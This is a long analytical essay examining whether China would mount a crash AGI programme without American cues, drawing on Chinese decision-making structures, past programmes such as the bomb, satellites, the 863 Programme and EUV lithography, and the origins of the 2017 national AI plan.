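# Would China launch a crash AI programme without cues from the United States?

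## The question, the terms and how Beijing decides

Analysts of US–China relations disagree about whether the Chinese state would mobilise to build the most advanced AI if the United States gave no sign of racing to do so. The question is hypothetical, since American companies and officials have been giving such signs for years. It still matters, because people on both sides of the American debate about how fast to build AI rely on answers that few of them defend.

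People who want the United States to race usually assume that China is already racing. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes often hearing the argument that America has to slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attribute a more hopeful argument for racing to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching human-level AI before authoritarian states do.

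Advocates of restraint tend to assume that China would not race alone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem determined to race but may feel it has to if the idea of a race takes hold. The essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, writes that a race is easy to win when only one side is running, and that the runner may create the race it claimed to be avoiding. Governments have misjudged rivals before. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, later came to believe that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of the project's haste.

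Both camps could also be wrong. If Beijing would keep to its present course whatever Washington did, American haste would not provoke China, and American restraint would do less harm than its critics fear.

### AGI and its Chinese name

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Superintelligence means AI far beyond that level. Definitions of AGI vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), mostly describes AGI as a system that performs a wide range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used a much more demanding definition when it called in 2024 for a Manhattan Project for AGI. It said such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds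 at every task", as quoted in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*.

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean AGI in the American sense, or merely "general-purpose AI", a system that handles more than one kind of task. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, first used it in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in a staged debate of April 2025 on whether China is racing, points to an article that followed in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. The article contrasted the term with "specialized AI" and described systems that can do several things, not machines that outthink people. Local governments have since announced initiatives under the same name, but the details concern healthcare, urban management and self-driving cars. Translating the phrase as "AGI" every time would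 make plans for applications such as hospital software look like an AGI programme.

### What would count as a crash programme

A crash programme is a centrally ordered effort that concentrates money, people and equipment on one technical goal, at high cost and with a deadline. In AI, it would have five marks that an outsider could look for: an order from the top leadership, a single goal, computing power pooled under one command, a deadline, and secrecy. China's model example is "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the drive for nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites that began in the mid-1950s. Cheung (2025), in *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, writes that China was so poor that its leaders could give serious money to only a few projects, which a high-level commission oversaw from 1962.

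Cheung reports that by mid-2024 the Party commission that now selects China's major science projects had approved several, but Beijing had publicly announced only one, on deep-earth and mineral resources. The lack of an announced crash AI programme is therefore little evidence that none exists. Computing power is harder to hide. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes tracking Chinese efforts through the energy that data centres draw from the grid. The writers at ChinaTalk say that a radical centralisation of resources, together with a change of tone in public statements, could signal that Beijing had changed course.

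Most Chinese AI policy does not resemble a crash programme. AI+, which the State Council (China's cabinet) set out in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. Its targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035 concern the use of AI across the whole economy rather than a single technical result. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) then drew up a version for factories, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which carries the names of eight bodies, including the education ministry, the commerce ministry and the market regulator. A group that broad is suited to promoting adoption but not to running a crash programme.

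The whole-nation system (举国体制) is harder to classify. It is China's practice of pooling state, academic and company resources for a national technical goal, and Xi Jinping's government promotes a "new" version that gives companies a larger role. Cheung counts two dozen national consortia under it, led by state-owned enterprises, in fields from industrial software to carbon capture. Official sources credit the system with progress on COVID vaccines, semiconductors and lunar exploration, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*. A crash programme for AI would almost certainly use this system. But the system operates all the time and serves many goals at once, so AI's inclusion in it is weak evidence of a crash programme.

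Chinese companies have ambitions of their own, which the state may or may not share. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, says "Our destination is AGI." jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the heads of Chinese laboratories now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research to build its own better successors. Founders can have these ambitions without government orders, and such ambitions largely drive the American contest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the actual race to AGI is between companies, mostly American ones.

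### Four kinds of cue

A cue is an American act, statement or technical result that Beijing could read as a sign that AI is decisive or that a race has begun. What counts is the reading, whatever Washington intended. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, makes the general point that stability hinges on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its objective state. Cues come in four kinds:

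- Technical demonstrations, such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, reports that the alarming gap it exposed led China's leaders to rethink how far to control technology companies and how far to encourage them.
- Government programmes. A funded, state-run American AGI project would be the plainest case. The commission's recommendation of 2024 was advice to Congress, a much weaker signal.
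- Restrictions, above all the export controls on advanced chips. These have moved in both directions. In December 2025, as Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* recounts, President Trump announced that his administration would license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.
- Rhetoric. Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in September 2026 he adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI. Beijing's foreign ministry answered that it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

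These cues give Beijing different information. A working system proves that something can be done. A chip ban shows what Washington thinks is worth denying to China, but also removes some of the means China would use to act on that knowledge. Statements are easy to make, which gives Beijing a reason to discount them. Washington also controls only some of the American cues. It can hold back programmes, restrictions and speeches, but private laboratories would go on producing technical demonstrations even if it did.

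### Who decides in Beijing

Final authority rests with Xi, the Party's general secretary, who works through the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee. Outside experts brief the Politburo at study sessions, after which Xi states priorities; AI was the subject in October 2018 and again in April 2025. The State Council issues the major national plans, including the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 (the 2017 plan) and AI+. Since 2023 a Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, has overseen science strategy and chosen the major research projects. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee and once Xi's chief of staff, heads it, and the Ministry of Science and Technology serves as its office. By Sheehan's account, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the ministries and leads on AI+.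 MIIT handles industrial uses, and the Cyberspace Administration writes and enforces most of the binding rules. A separate group within the Central Military Commission oversees defence research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering advise, partly through commissioned reports, which state bodies order when preparing a policy. The academies also have a direct link to the leadership; Ding addressed both general assemblies in July 2026, according to People's Daily's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026). Some of the academies' work compares China with leading countries. In 2019 the engineering academy did this for manufacturing and found China behind in 15 of 26 sectors.

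Outsiders see little of how these bodies deal with one another. Sheehan calls parts of his own map informed speculation. The planning agency received its coordinating role over AI after ChatGPT appeared, but the leadership never announced it. Beijing has not published the membership of the Science and Technology Commission either. An order for a crash programme would probably pass through that commission or the military one, and foreign analysts might learn of it late.

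### Three answers

The reactive view is that China would launch a crash programme only in response to a cue from the United States. Rendall and colleagues come closest to holding this view. They see little sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they fear it would start trying if the United States raced.

On the self-starting view, China would launch a crash programme without a US cue, or already has. Johnson (2025) traces general AI from the 2017 plan to AI+ in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* and concludes that it is now a top-priority project of the Party's planning apparatus. He stops short of the full self-starting view, because he denies that the pursuit is a "quixotic moonshot" and describes frontier research and everyday use as advancing together, which does not amount to a crash programme by the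 five marks above.

On the steady-course view, China would not launch a crash programme with or without cues from the United States. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi sees AI as enabling a huge number of industries, and that China's leaders, unlike Americans, do not judge each new result by whether it brings AGI closer. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise finds Chinese officials intent on domestic uses that they can monitor and steer. These accounts describe how Beijing thinks now, but they do not establish that no cue could change its course, which is the claim that most needs evidence. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, whom Thompson also interviewed, thinks Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most people believe, but as fast followers that let others make the breakthrough and then copy it cheaply.

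### A counterfactual with no clean case

As of December 2026, American laboratories lead, and the best Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap at the frontier has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. The American lead in computing power is much larger. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan judged that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI.

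China has therefore always made its AI policy with American results in view, and nobody has observed what it would do without them. Its leaders committed themselves early, setting up a state semiconductor fund in 2014 and issuing the 2017 plan five years before ChatGPT, but American companies were already at the front of the field. ChinaTalk found no moonshot or centralised push in early 2025. That finding fits both the steady-course view and the reactive view, since the American cues up to then may have been too weak to prompt a crash programme.

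The counterfactual also has a mild and a severe version. In the mild version, the US government gives no cues but American laboratories carry on as before. In the severe version, the laboratories also produce nothing that would impress Beijing. A Chinese programme launched in response to ChatGPT, without any American government project, would look self-started under the mild version, although it would still be a response to an American cue.

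The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind has a weakness. China's earlier crash programmes show what has triggered such efforts, but there are few of them, and China was poor and felt threatened when it launched the first. The drafting history of the 2017 plan can show whether work began before or after the American events that supposedly caused it. Official texts record declared aims, but in ambiguous language. Military authors show which foreign programmes Chinese officers measure themselves against, but these authors do not allocate chips. Spending is a better guide to priorities than words because it is expensive to fake, but it is hard to tell from a data centre whether its backers feared America or wanted economic growth.

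Beijing's responses since 2024 are the closest thing to an experiment, because American cues have varied in strength and even in direction over that time. But China's own AI results were changing too. In early 2025 DeepSeek released R1, the first Chinese model that many observers considered a real frontier breakthrough, and Johnson notes that Xi's April study session on AI followed within months. Anyone who attributes that session to American pressure has to explain why R1's success would not have been enough to prompt it.

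## What set off China's earlier crash programmes

Since 1955 China's leaders have ordered a few technical efforts large and urgent enough to compare with a crash AI programme. Most of them followed a foreign threat or achievement. It is harder to show that these events caused the programmes, because China trailed the leading countries in nearly every field, so anyone who wanted a programme could point to a recent foreign achievement.

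### The bomb

The usual explanation for China's nuclear programme is American nuclear threats. Du (2019), a weapons scientist, gives the Chinese version in *“两弹一星”和工程科技的创新发展*. The Pentagon studied using atomic weapons during the Korean War, and in the spring of 1953 the United States moved nuclear-armed missiles to Okinawa. That October it adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons like any others in a war with the Soviet Union or China. In September 1954 Chinese forces shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and the United States threatened a nuclear attack. On 15 January 1955 Mao Zedong and the Party Secretariat decided to build a bomb.

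The American Nuclear Museum calls China's decision to build nuclear weapons largely a response to the nuclear threat. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) treats the Taiwan crisis as central and quotes Mao telling the Politburo in April 1956, "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing."

One of the threats on Du's list came too late to influence Mao's decision in January 1955 to build a bomb. President Eisenhower told reporters that the United States would use small tactical nuclear weapons in a Far Eastern war, but not until March 1955. *The Taiwan Strait Crisis 1954-58* (Kulacki, 2020) gives the same month for the public threat. The other threats came before the decision, but they explain why Mao wanted a bomb better than why he ordered one that January.

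Chinese and Russian archives help explain the timing. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) traces the Party's interest back to 1946, when Mao publicly dismissed the atomic bomb as a paper tiger while his secret service chief began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists who understood rockets and nuclear energy. In October 1954 Mao asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help. Khrushchev, taken by surprise, advised him to spend the money on the economy and rely on Soviet protection. But Khrushchev wanted Mao's support in the power struggle that followed Stalin's death, so he offered a small research reactor. Geologists had meanwhile made progress in finding uranium in Liaoning and Guangxi. The minister of geology and the head of the national physics institute reported to the January meeting. In the remarks that Shen and Xia quote, which do not mention the Americans, Mao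 said that the leadership had been too busy for the matter until then, and that China had to succeed now that the Soviet Union was helping.

The missile programme began in 1956. Qian Xuesen, an engineer who had worked on American rockets before the United States deported him, reported to the military leadership that March, and within weeks the government had set up a committee to run the work.

Soviet help grew and then stopped. In October 1957 Moscow promised China a model atomic bomb and the accompanying technical documents. The next summer China shelled Jinmen again without consulting its ally, and Khrushchev began to fear that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership told Beijing that it was withholding the model, and by August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear advisers had left. The Chinese later code-named their bomb 596, after the year and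 month of the refusal. They also gave themselves eight years to stockpile bombs, and Premier Zhou Enlai told the responsible ministry to drop lesser projects and called for the whole economy to support the work. China tested its first device on 16 October 1964, five years after the refusal.

Shen and Xia judge that the Soviet withdrawal slowed China's nuclear programme and may have hardened Mao's resolve. The withdrawal did not start the programme, which was already four years old and had priority for resources. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes guidelines from July 1958 that put the bomb ahead of the country's other projects.

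### A satellite to match Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Kulacki and Lewis (2009), in *A Place for One's Mat*, use Chinese histories and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Mao visited Moscow four weeks after the launch and came away impressed. Chinese scientists published articles on what satellites could do, and in May 1958 Mao announced that China would have one too. He wanted it to weigh at least two tons and rejected anything as small as the American "chicken egg".

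During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise China within fifteen years, the Chinese Academy of Sciences made the satellite its top priority for the year. The academy's leaders got carried away and promised a launch by October 1959, although they had no rocket. When they sent a delegation to Moscow to ask for help, a Soviet official lectured its members on how difficult satellites were and advised them to forget the idea. In January 1959 Deng Xiaoping, then a senior Party official, told the team to begin with small research rockets.

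The project revived only when China had a way to launch a satellite. In late 1964 the geophysicist Zhao Jiuzhang watched a missile test and wrote to Zhou Enlai that the missiles China was already developing could also carry a satellite. The leadership approved a new plan in May 1965, and the satellite reached orbit in April 1970. By then the Cultural Revolution had driven Zhao to his death, and his successor had removed the scientific instruments, so the satellite could do little except play a patriotic tune.

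So a Soviet cue produced an order within eight months, but the order achieved little until China's own missiles were ready seven years later. The United States had little to do with the original decision, though American satellites entered the argument in 1965, when the general in charge of defence science remarked that one had spotted the preparations for China's nuclear test.

### Star Wars and the 863 Programme

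On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence plan that critics nicknamed Star Wars. The speech did not mention China, but it set off an argument among senior Chinese experts that lasted almost three years. According to Kulacki and Lewis, some Chinese scientists thought missile defence was partly a pretext and that the real aim was to push American technology and the American economy further ahead. One camp wanted China to respond with a high-technology programme. Their opponents preferred modest projects with quick returns until the country was richer. Neither camp could win the argument, so policy did not change during that time.

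Four veterans of the nuclear weapons programme broke the deadlock. On 3 March 1986 they wrote to Deng, by then China's most powerful leader, and bypassed the bureaucracy by sending the letter through an old colleague who was Deng's son-in-law. They cited the Star Wars plan and the reactions it would provoke around the world. Eureka, a European research programme, and a ten-year Japanese science plan also worried Chinese scientists at the time, according to Liu (2019) in *863计划*. Deng answered within two days and told the premier not to delay. Some 200 experts then worked out the details, the Politburo Standing Committee approved the plan in October, and the leadership issued it on 18 November, according to the Shanghai news outlet Kankanews. The programme was named 863 after the year and month of the letter.

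The size of the grant astonished the scientists who had asked for it. When officials wanted an estimate from Wang Ganchang, one of the four, he was reluctant to name a large sum. Kulacki and Lewis put his request at 10 million yuan, while Xinmin Weekly (2019) puts it at 200 million a year. The leadership granted 10 billion, about half of the 1986 defence budget. The planners expected the work to take around fifteen years. If spread evenly over that time, the money would come to about 3 percent of the 1986 defence budget each year, which is generous for research but far below the scale of the bomb programme.

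863 was not really a crash programme. It covered seven fields, with biotechnology listed first, and aimed to keep up with the world's frontier and narrow China's gap. The experts who drew it up disagreed about whether to concentrate on weapons, and in April 1986 Deng decided to put civilian uses first. That would be an odd choice for a leader who saw Star Wars mainly as a military threat. It fits better with the account in RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009), in which the four scientists warned Deng that decades of concentration on weapons had crippled civilian science and that China would miss a technological revolution. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, also attributes the proposal to worldwide technological change and competition. Reagan's speech seems to have started an argument about China's general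 backwardness, which Deng then resolved on economic grounds.

### Chips

Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, a second in 2019 with about 204 billion, and a third in May 2024 with 344 billion. The first fund came years before the export controls of October 2022, with which the Biden administration tried to cut China off from advanced chips and the machines that make them. The later funds followed at intervals of about five years, so a new fund in 2024 would not have been surprising even without the controls. American pressure does not explain why China created the funds, though it probably helps to explain why they grew.

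The secret effort to build lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, fits the reactive view much better. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, a technology that only ASML of the Netherlands has mastered. People with knowledge of the project told Reuters (*Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*, 2025) that former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

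The chip project resembles the bomb programme more than any other recent effort does. It has a single goal and a deadline. The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The project is part of a chip strategy that Ding Xuexiang, the Standing Committee member in charge of science, runs for Xi. The telecoms company Huawei coordinates a network of firms and state institutes with thousands of engineers. One recruit received a signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and found former colleagues there who were also using aliases. Some Huawei staff sleep at their workplaces and are not allowed to go home during the week.

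The timing suggests that American pressure was a cause. In 2018 the United States began urging the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China. In 2019 it put Huawei on a trade blacklist. That year China began a drive to hire chip experts from abroad, with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan. Reuters describes the prototype as the culmination of a six-year push for self-sufficiency, which would also have begun in about 2019. The controls of October 2022 therefore reinforced an effort already under way. One person involved told Reuters that China wants the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains".

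However, Beijing wanted a strong chip industry and might have pursued EUV even if ASML had been free to sell to China, because its push began just as the technology proved commercially viable. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but the technology did not yield commercial chips until 2019. The restrictions probably made the effort more urgent and more secretive. In 2026 Reuters still considered the Chinese EUV machine years from production, although a source told the agency that China had begun producing its own lithography machines of a less advanced type.

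### Being refused

In several of these programmes, China did more of the work itself after it failed to get technology from abroad. The Soviet Union withheld the model bomb in 1959, and China carried on alone. In the late 1970s Deng tried to buy a communications satellite from the United States, but he gave up after long negotiations that left the Chinese side feeling slighted, and put new energy into the home-built version. In the 1990s China considered buying a complete Soyuz spacecraft from Russia, failed to reach a deal and did most of the work itself. The lithography programme also fits this pattern.

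In each case Beijing already wanted the technology before anyone refused to supply it. The refusal closed off the cheaper option of buying and strengthened the people who had long argued for self-reliance. If this precedent holds, American chip controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips, which it is doing, but a weaker reason to launch a crash programme for AGI, unless its leaders already want AGI for themselves.

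### Programmes without a shock, and shocks without a programme

Some of China's largest state projects had little or no foreign trigger. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) notes that China built 40,000 kilometres of high-speed railway in under sixteen years, and treats such achievements as part of a policy, dating from Deng, of using science and technology to develop the economy. The state's support for electric cars, which began in earnest in 2009, also had largely domestic aims, which were to reduce oil imports, clean the air in cities and give Chinese carmakers an opening. Neither project was a crash programme, since both spread existing technology across a vast market, much as the AI+ policy is meant to do. But they show that Beijing can spend heavily for a long time without feeling threatened by a rival.

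China's first communications satellite comes closer to being a counterexample. In March 1974 three telegraph workers wrote to Zhou Enlai, warning that other countries were filling up the places in the orbit best suited to communications satellites, where they stay above a fixed point on the ground. A year later the leadership approved a satellite. Deng, who pushed the decision through, later spoke of the satellite mainly as a way to bring good teachers to the whole country by television. Other countries were involved only as rivals for places in orbit, and nobody had threatened or surprised China.

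Crewed spaceflight fits the reactive view least well, because China's decisions did not match the foreign cues. The Soviet Union put a man in orbit in 1961, and Americans walked on the moon in 1969. Mao approved a Chinese crewed programme in July 1970, and the air force chose twenty trainee astronauts. In September 1971 the defence minister, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash while apparently fleeing the country after a plot against Mao. Lin had close ties to the air force, and Mao disbanded the astronaut corps soon afterwards. The programme also had no money, and one official recalled going from office to office with empty hands. In March 1978 Qian Xuesen was still looking for support for a crash programme to put a Chinese astronaut in space by 1985. Deng cancelled the effort that August, saying that China "should not participate in the space race" and should concentrate on useful satellites.

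The idea came back through the 863 Programme, whose space experts concluded in the late 1980s that a great power of the next century would need a space station. Officials argued about it for more than five years. Opponents said the money would be better spent elsewhere and saw no point in repeating what the superpowers had done decades before. The Politburo Standing Committee approved the programme in September 1992, nine years after Reagan's speech and after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Kulacki and Lewis identify no new foreign act behind the decision. They describe a well-placed official who warned that China was losing its standing in space, an admiral who assured the leadership that it could afford the cost over several decades, and a premier, Li Peng, who doubted that the decision was wise but called it "a decision that must be made". The programme did have a crash programme's deadline,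 because its managers had assured the leadership of a first launch by 1999. When the work fell behind, they converted a ground-test capsule and flew it. The first Chinese astronaut reached orbit in 2003.

### The cases compared

| Effort | Foreign event beforehand | Who pushed for it | Time to a decision | Resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | American nuclear threats; Soviet offer of help, October 1954 | Mao | Three months after Mao asked Khrushchev for help | Priority over other projects; Soviet equipment and training until 1960 | First test, 1964 |
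| First satellite | Sputnik, October 1957 | Academy scientists and Mao | Under eight months, but a workable plan only in 1965 | The military's missiles; more than 200 research projects | In orbit, 1970 |
| Crewed spaceflight, first attempt | Soviet and American flights from 1961 | Space scientists | Four years from first study to approval in 1970 | Very little money | Cancelled, 1978 |
| Communications satellite | Other countries filling the best orbit | Three telegraph workers, then Deng | One year | A top-three priority in defence science from 1977 | In service, 1984 |
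| 863 Programme | Star Wars speech, March 1983; Eureka | Four weapons scientists | Three years of debate, then seven months | 10 billion yuan | Long-term research in seven fields |
| Crewed spaceflight, second attempt | None that was new | Space officials and an admiral | More than five years | Enough for several decades of work | First astronaut, 2003 |
| Chip funds | None clear in 2014; American restrictions before the later funds | Central government | Not public | About 139, 204 and 344 billion yuan | Continuing |
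| EUV lithography | American pressure on the Netherlands from 2018 | Not public | About a year | Thousands of engineers | Prototype, 2025 |
| High-speed rail | None clear | Central government | Gradual | A national construction programme | 40,000 km in under sixteen years |

The delays between foreign shocks and Chinese programmes vary too much for the shocks alone to explain the programmes. Beijing moved fastest when the leader himself wanted the project, as Mao did with the bomb and the satellite, or when foreigners were cutting off something China already depended on. When a foreign event only suggested that China was falling behind, officials argued for years, and the outcome depended on money and on who could get a letter to the top leadership.

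### Why the record is hard to read

The nine cases span three different eras. Kulacki and Lewis are reluctant to generalise from their space histories, which they find less alike the more they learn from Chinese sources. Mao could order a two-ton satellite out of pride, while his successors had to deal with committees, budgets and opponents. Today's government can also afford several large programmes at once, so it may start one in response to a smaller threat than Mao's government needed.

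The selection of cases is a bigger problem, because historians write about the programmes that went ahead, and each has an origin story. Nobody has listed the foreign breakthroughs that Chinese leaders heard about and ignored, or the proposals they turned down. The record of Qian's failed 1978 appeal survives because he was famous enough for a publisher to collect his letters. With a full list, foreign cues would almost certainly look like much weaker predictors of Chinese programmes.

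The people who propose programmes also have good reason to talk up foreign threats. The four scientists of 1986 wanted money for research, and Star Wars was the best argument available. China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* describes the rocket engineer Ren Xinmin arguing for a space station because the gap with other space powers would otherwise widen, which had already been true for a quarter of a century. Political authorities also vet the published Chinese histories, and it suits them to say that China built the bomb only because the Americans forced it to.

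Methods can also outlive the threat that produced them. Feigenbaum (2003), in *China's Techno-Warriors*, points out that China developed its military style of managing technology between 1950 and 1969, when it faced the greatest danger from abroad, and kept it when its surroundings were perhaps the safest since the 1840s. If he is right, the institutions that could run a crash programme no longer need a foreign threat to survive. Both the men who wrote to Deng in 1986 and the case they made came out of those institutions.

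### Necessary, sufficient or only common

A foreign cue is not enough to set off a Chinese crash programme. Reagan's speech alone changed nothing in Chinese policy for three years, and China did not put an astronaut into space until more than three decades after the moon landing. An American cue is not necessary either. China's first satellite was a response to a Soviet achievement, and the leadership revived crewed spaceflight in 1992 without any new American act to prompt it. That decision is the best evidence here against a strict version of the reactive view.

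These cases cannot show whether China needs a foreign cue to start a crash programme, because it has always had a more advanced country to look to. Kulacki and Lewis think that Chinese decision-makers take their technical cues from the leading countries, and that fear of falling behind moved them more than hope of prestige. They compare the motive to wanting a place at the table rather than wanting to win a race. This explains the slow decisions as well as the fast ones, since a country that wants a place at the table can join late, and often for less money.

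In each of these cases, someone abroad had already shown that the technology worked. China set out to build a bomb ten years after Hiroshima, a satellite after Sputnik, and an EUV machine long after ASML had a prototype. A self-started Chinese drive for AGI would be different, because no country has built AGI yet. This pattern counts against the view that China would act unprompted, though less than it once would have, because China has since reached the frontier in some fields and has no foreign example to follow there. It also suggests that a working American system would influence Beijing more than American speeches or budgets would.

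## How the 2017 national AI plan came about

On 20 July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which committed China to leading the world in AI by 2030. A popular account traces the plan to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players of Go, the ancient Chinese board game. In this account, Chinese leaders reacted to its victories much as Americans had reacted to Sputnik.

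The dates only partly support that story. A national leader had apparently approved the idea behind the plan by September 2016, after AlphaGo's first famous victory but before its second, and before the White House published its reports on AI. Chinese ministries, provinces and companies had taken up AI even earlier, though mostly to modernise factories and services.

### What the State Council announced

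The plan's targets, as they appear in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), combine technical standing with industrial output.

| Year | Technical aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
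| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The core industry probably covers general-purpose components such as chips and learning algorithms, while related industries make products such as smart vehicles. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) cites an estimate of about 15 billion yuan for the core industry in 2017, so the first target required tenfold growth in three years.

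The State Council gave several reasons for the plan. The first was that AI had become "a new focus of international competition", with the major developed countries already treating it as a matter of national strength and security. The State Council also called AI a new engine for the economy and a way to cope with an ageing population, improve public services and maintain social stability. It admitted that China lacked major original results in theory, algorithms and high-end chips. The plan's opening pages can be read as a response to America or to China's own problems, so the sequence of events is better evidence of what prompted it.

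| Date | Step in China | Possible foreign cue |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025 | |
| July 2015 | Internet+ guidance | |
| March 2016 | | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol of South Korea |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year AI plan | |
| July 2016 | Beijing announces 15 science megaprojects, none of them for AI | |
| By 1 September 2016 | A leader has approved a strategy to 2030, and the engineering academy starts drafting | |
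| October 2016 | | First White House reports on AI |
| February 2017 | AI becomes the 16th megaproject | |
| March 2017 | The science minister says a national AI plan is coming | |
| May 2017 | | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie of China |
| July 2017 | The State Council completes the plan on the 8th and publishes it on the 20th | |

### AI policy before AlphaGo

*How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (He, 2017) traces significant state support for AI to 2006, when the State Council listed smart sensors, smart robots and virtual reality among the technologies to develop by 2020. In 2012 the science ministry added a five-year plan for smart manufacturing. Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy, covered robots, chips and automated factories. Internet+ was a policy for spreading internet technology through the rest of the economy, as AI+ is meant to do for AI today. It already included using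 AI to create new services and building up leading AI companies.

Many local governments also acted early. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, reports that ten provinces issued eleven AI plans in 2015. Guangdong published another in February 2016, a month before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Zeng concludes that the national plan was an upgrade of local initiatives. However, Zeng counts AI plans broadly, since Guangdong's was for "intelligent manufacturing", and Beijing may not have copied the provinces even though they moved first. But local officials already saw AI as a source of growth before the AlphaGo match.

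Chinese companies had gone further than the government. Baidu, the search company, hired the AI researcher Andrew Ng from Google in 2014 to expand its research. Paul Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich, in New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), argue that the government was building on private development already well under way. In November 2017 the science ministry named four companies to an AI "national team". It assigned smart cities to Alibaba, self-driving vehicles to Baidu, medical imaging to Tencent and voice recognition to iFlytek. The companies were already working on these projects, and Triolo and Goodrich suspect that officials wanted some of the credit.

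Chinese companies were already working on AI before the national plan, which shows that Chinese AI would have grown without one. Their early start is weaker evidence that China was acting independently of the United States, because they were closely watching Google and its peers and hiring from them.

AI was not yet a top priority for the state in 2016. The State Council's five-year plan for emerging industries, issued that year, placed AI sixth among 69 major tasks. According to Ding, the tasks ahead of it included rural broadband and better radio and television networks.

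### The academy's AI 2.0 study

Much of the plan's technical content came from a commissioned study by the Chinese Academy of Engineering called "AI 2.0". Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University and a member of the academy, led the study.

If the study began in 2015, AlphaGo could not have triggered it. In *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (Wu, Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), Pan and other participants thank the AI 2.0 project and give the plan's dates as "2015–2030". This may mean that the work began in 2015, but 2015 could equally be just the baseline for a fifteen-year plan.

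The first firm date is 1 September 2016, when the academy convened an expert committee to plan the project. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) says the science ministry had commissioned the academy to draft a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. The ministry was acting on an idea approved by "the governor of China", probably a clumsy translation of a phrase for a national leader. So the proposal reached the leadership before September 2016, and the ambition to lead by 2030 was already part of it. It is unclear whether the academy first took up the subject before or after March 2016.

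Pan explained his own reasoning in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016). He mentions AlphaGo's victory and the attention it attracted, but only as one of many developments. He also cites Google's purchase of a tiny company founded by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and IBM's use of its Watson system in hospitals. Pan counts about 140 acquisitions of AI start-ups by large technology companies since 2011. He therefore draws heavily on American business to argue for action, but does not present any single American achievement as a turning point.

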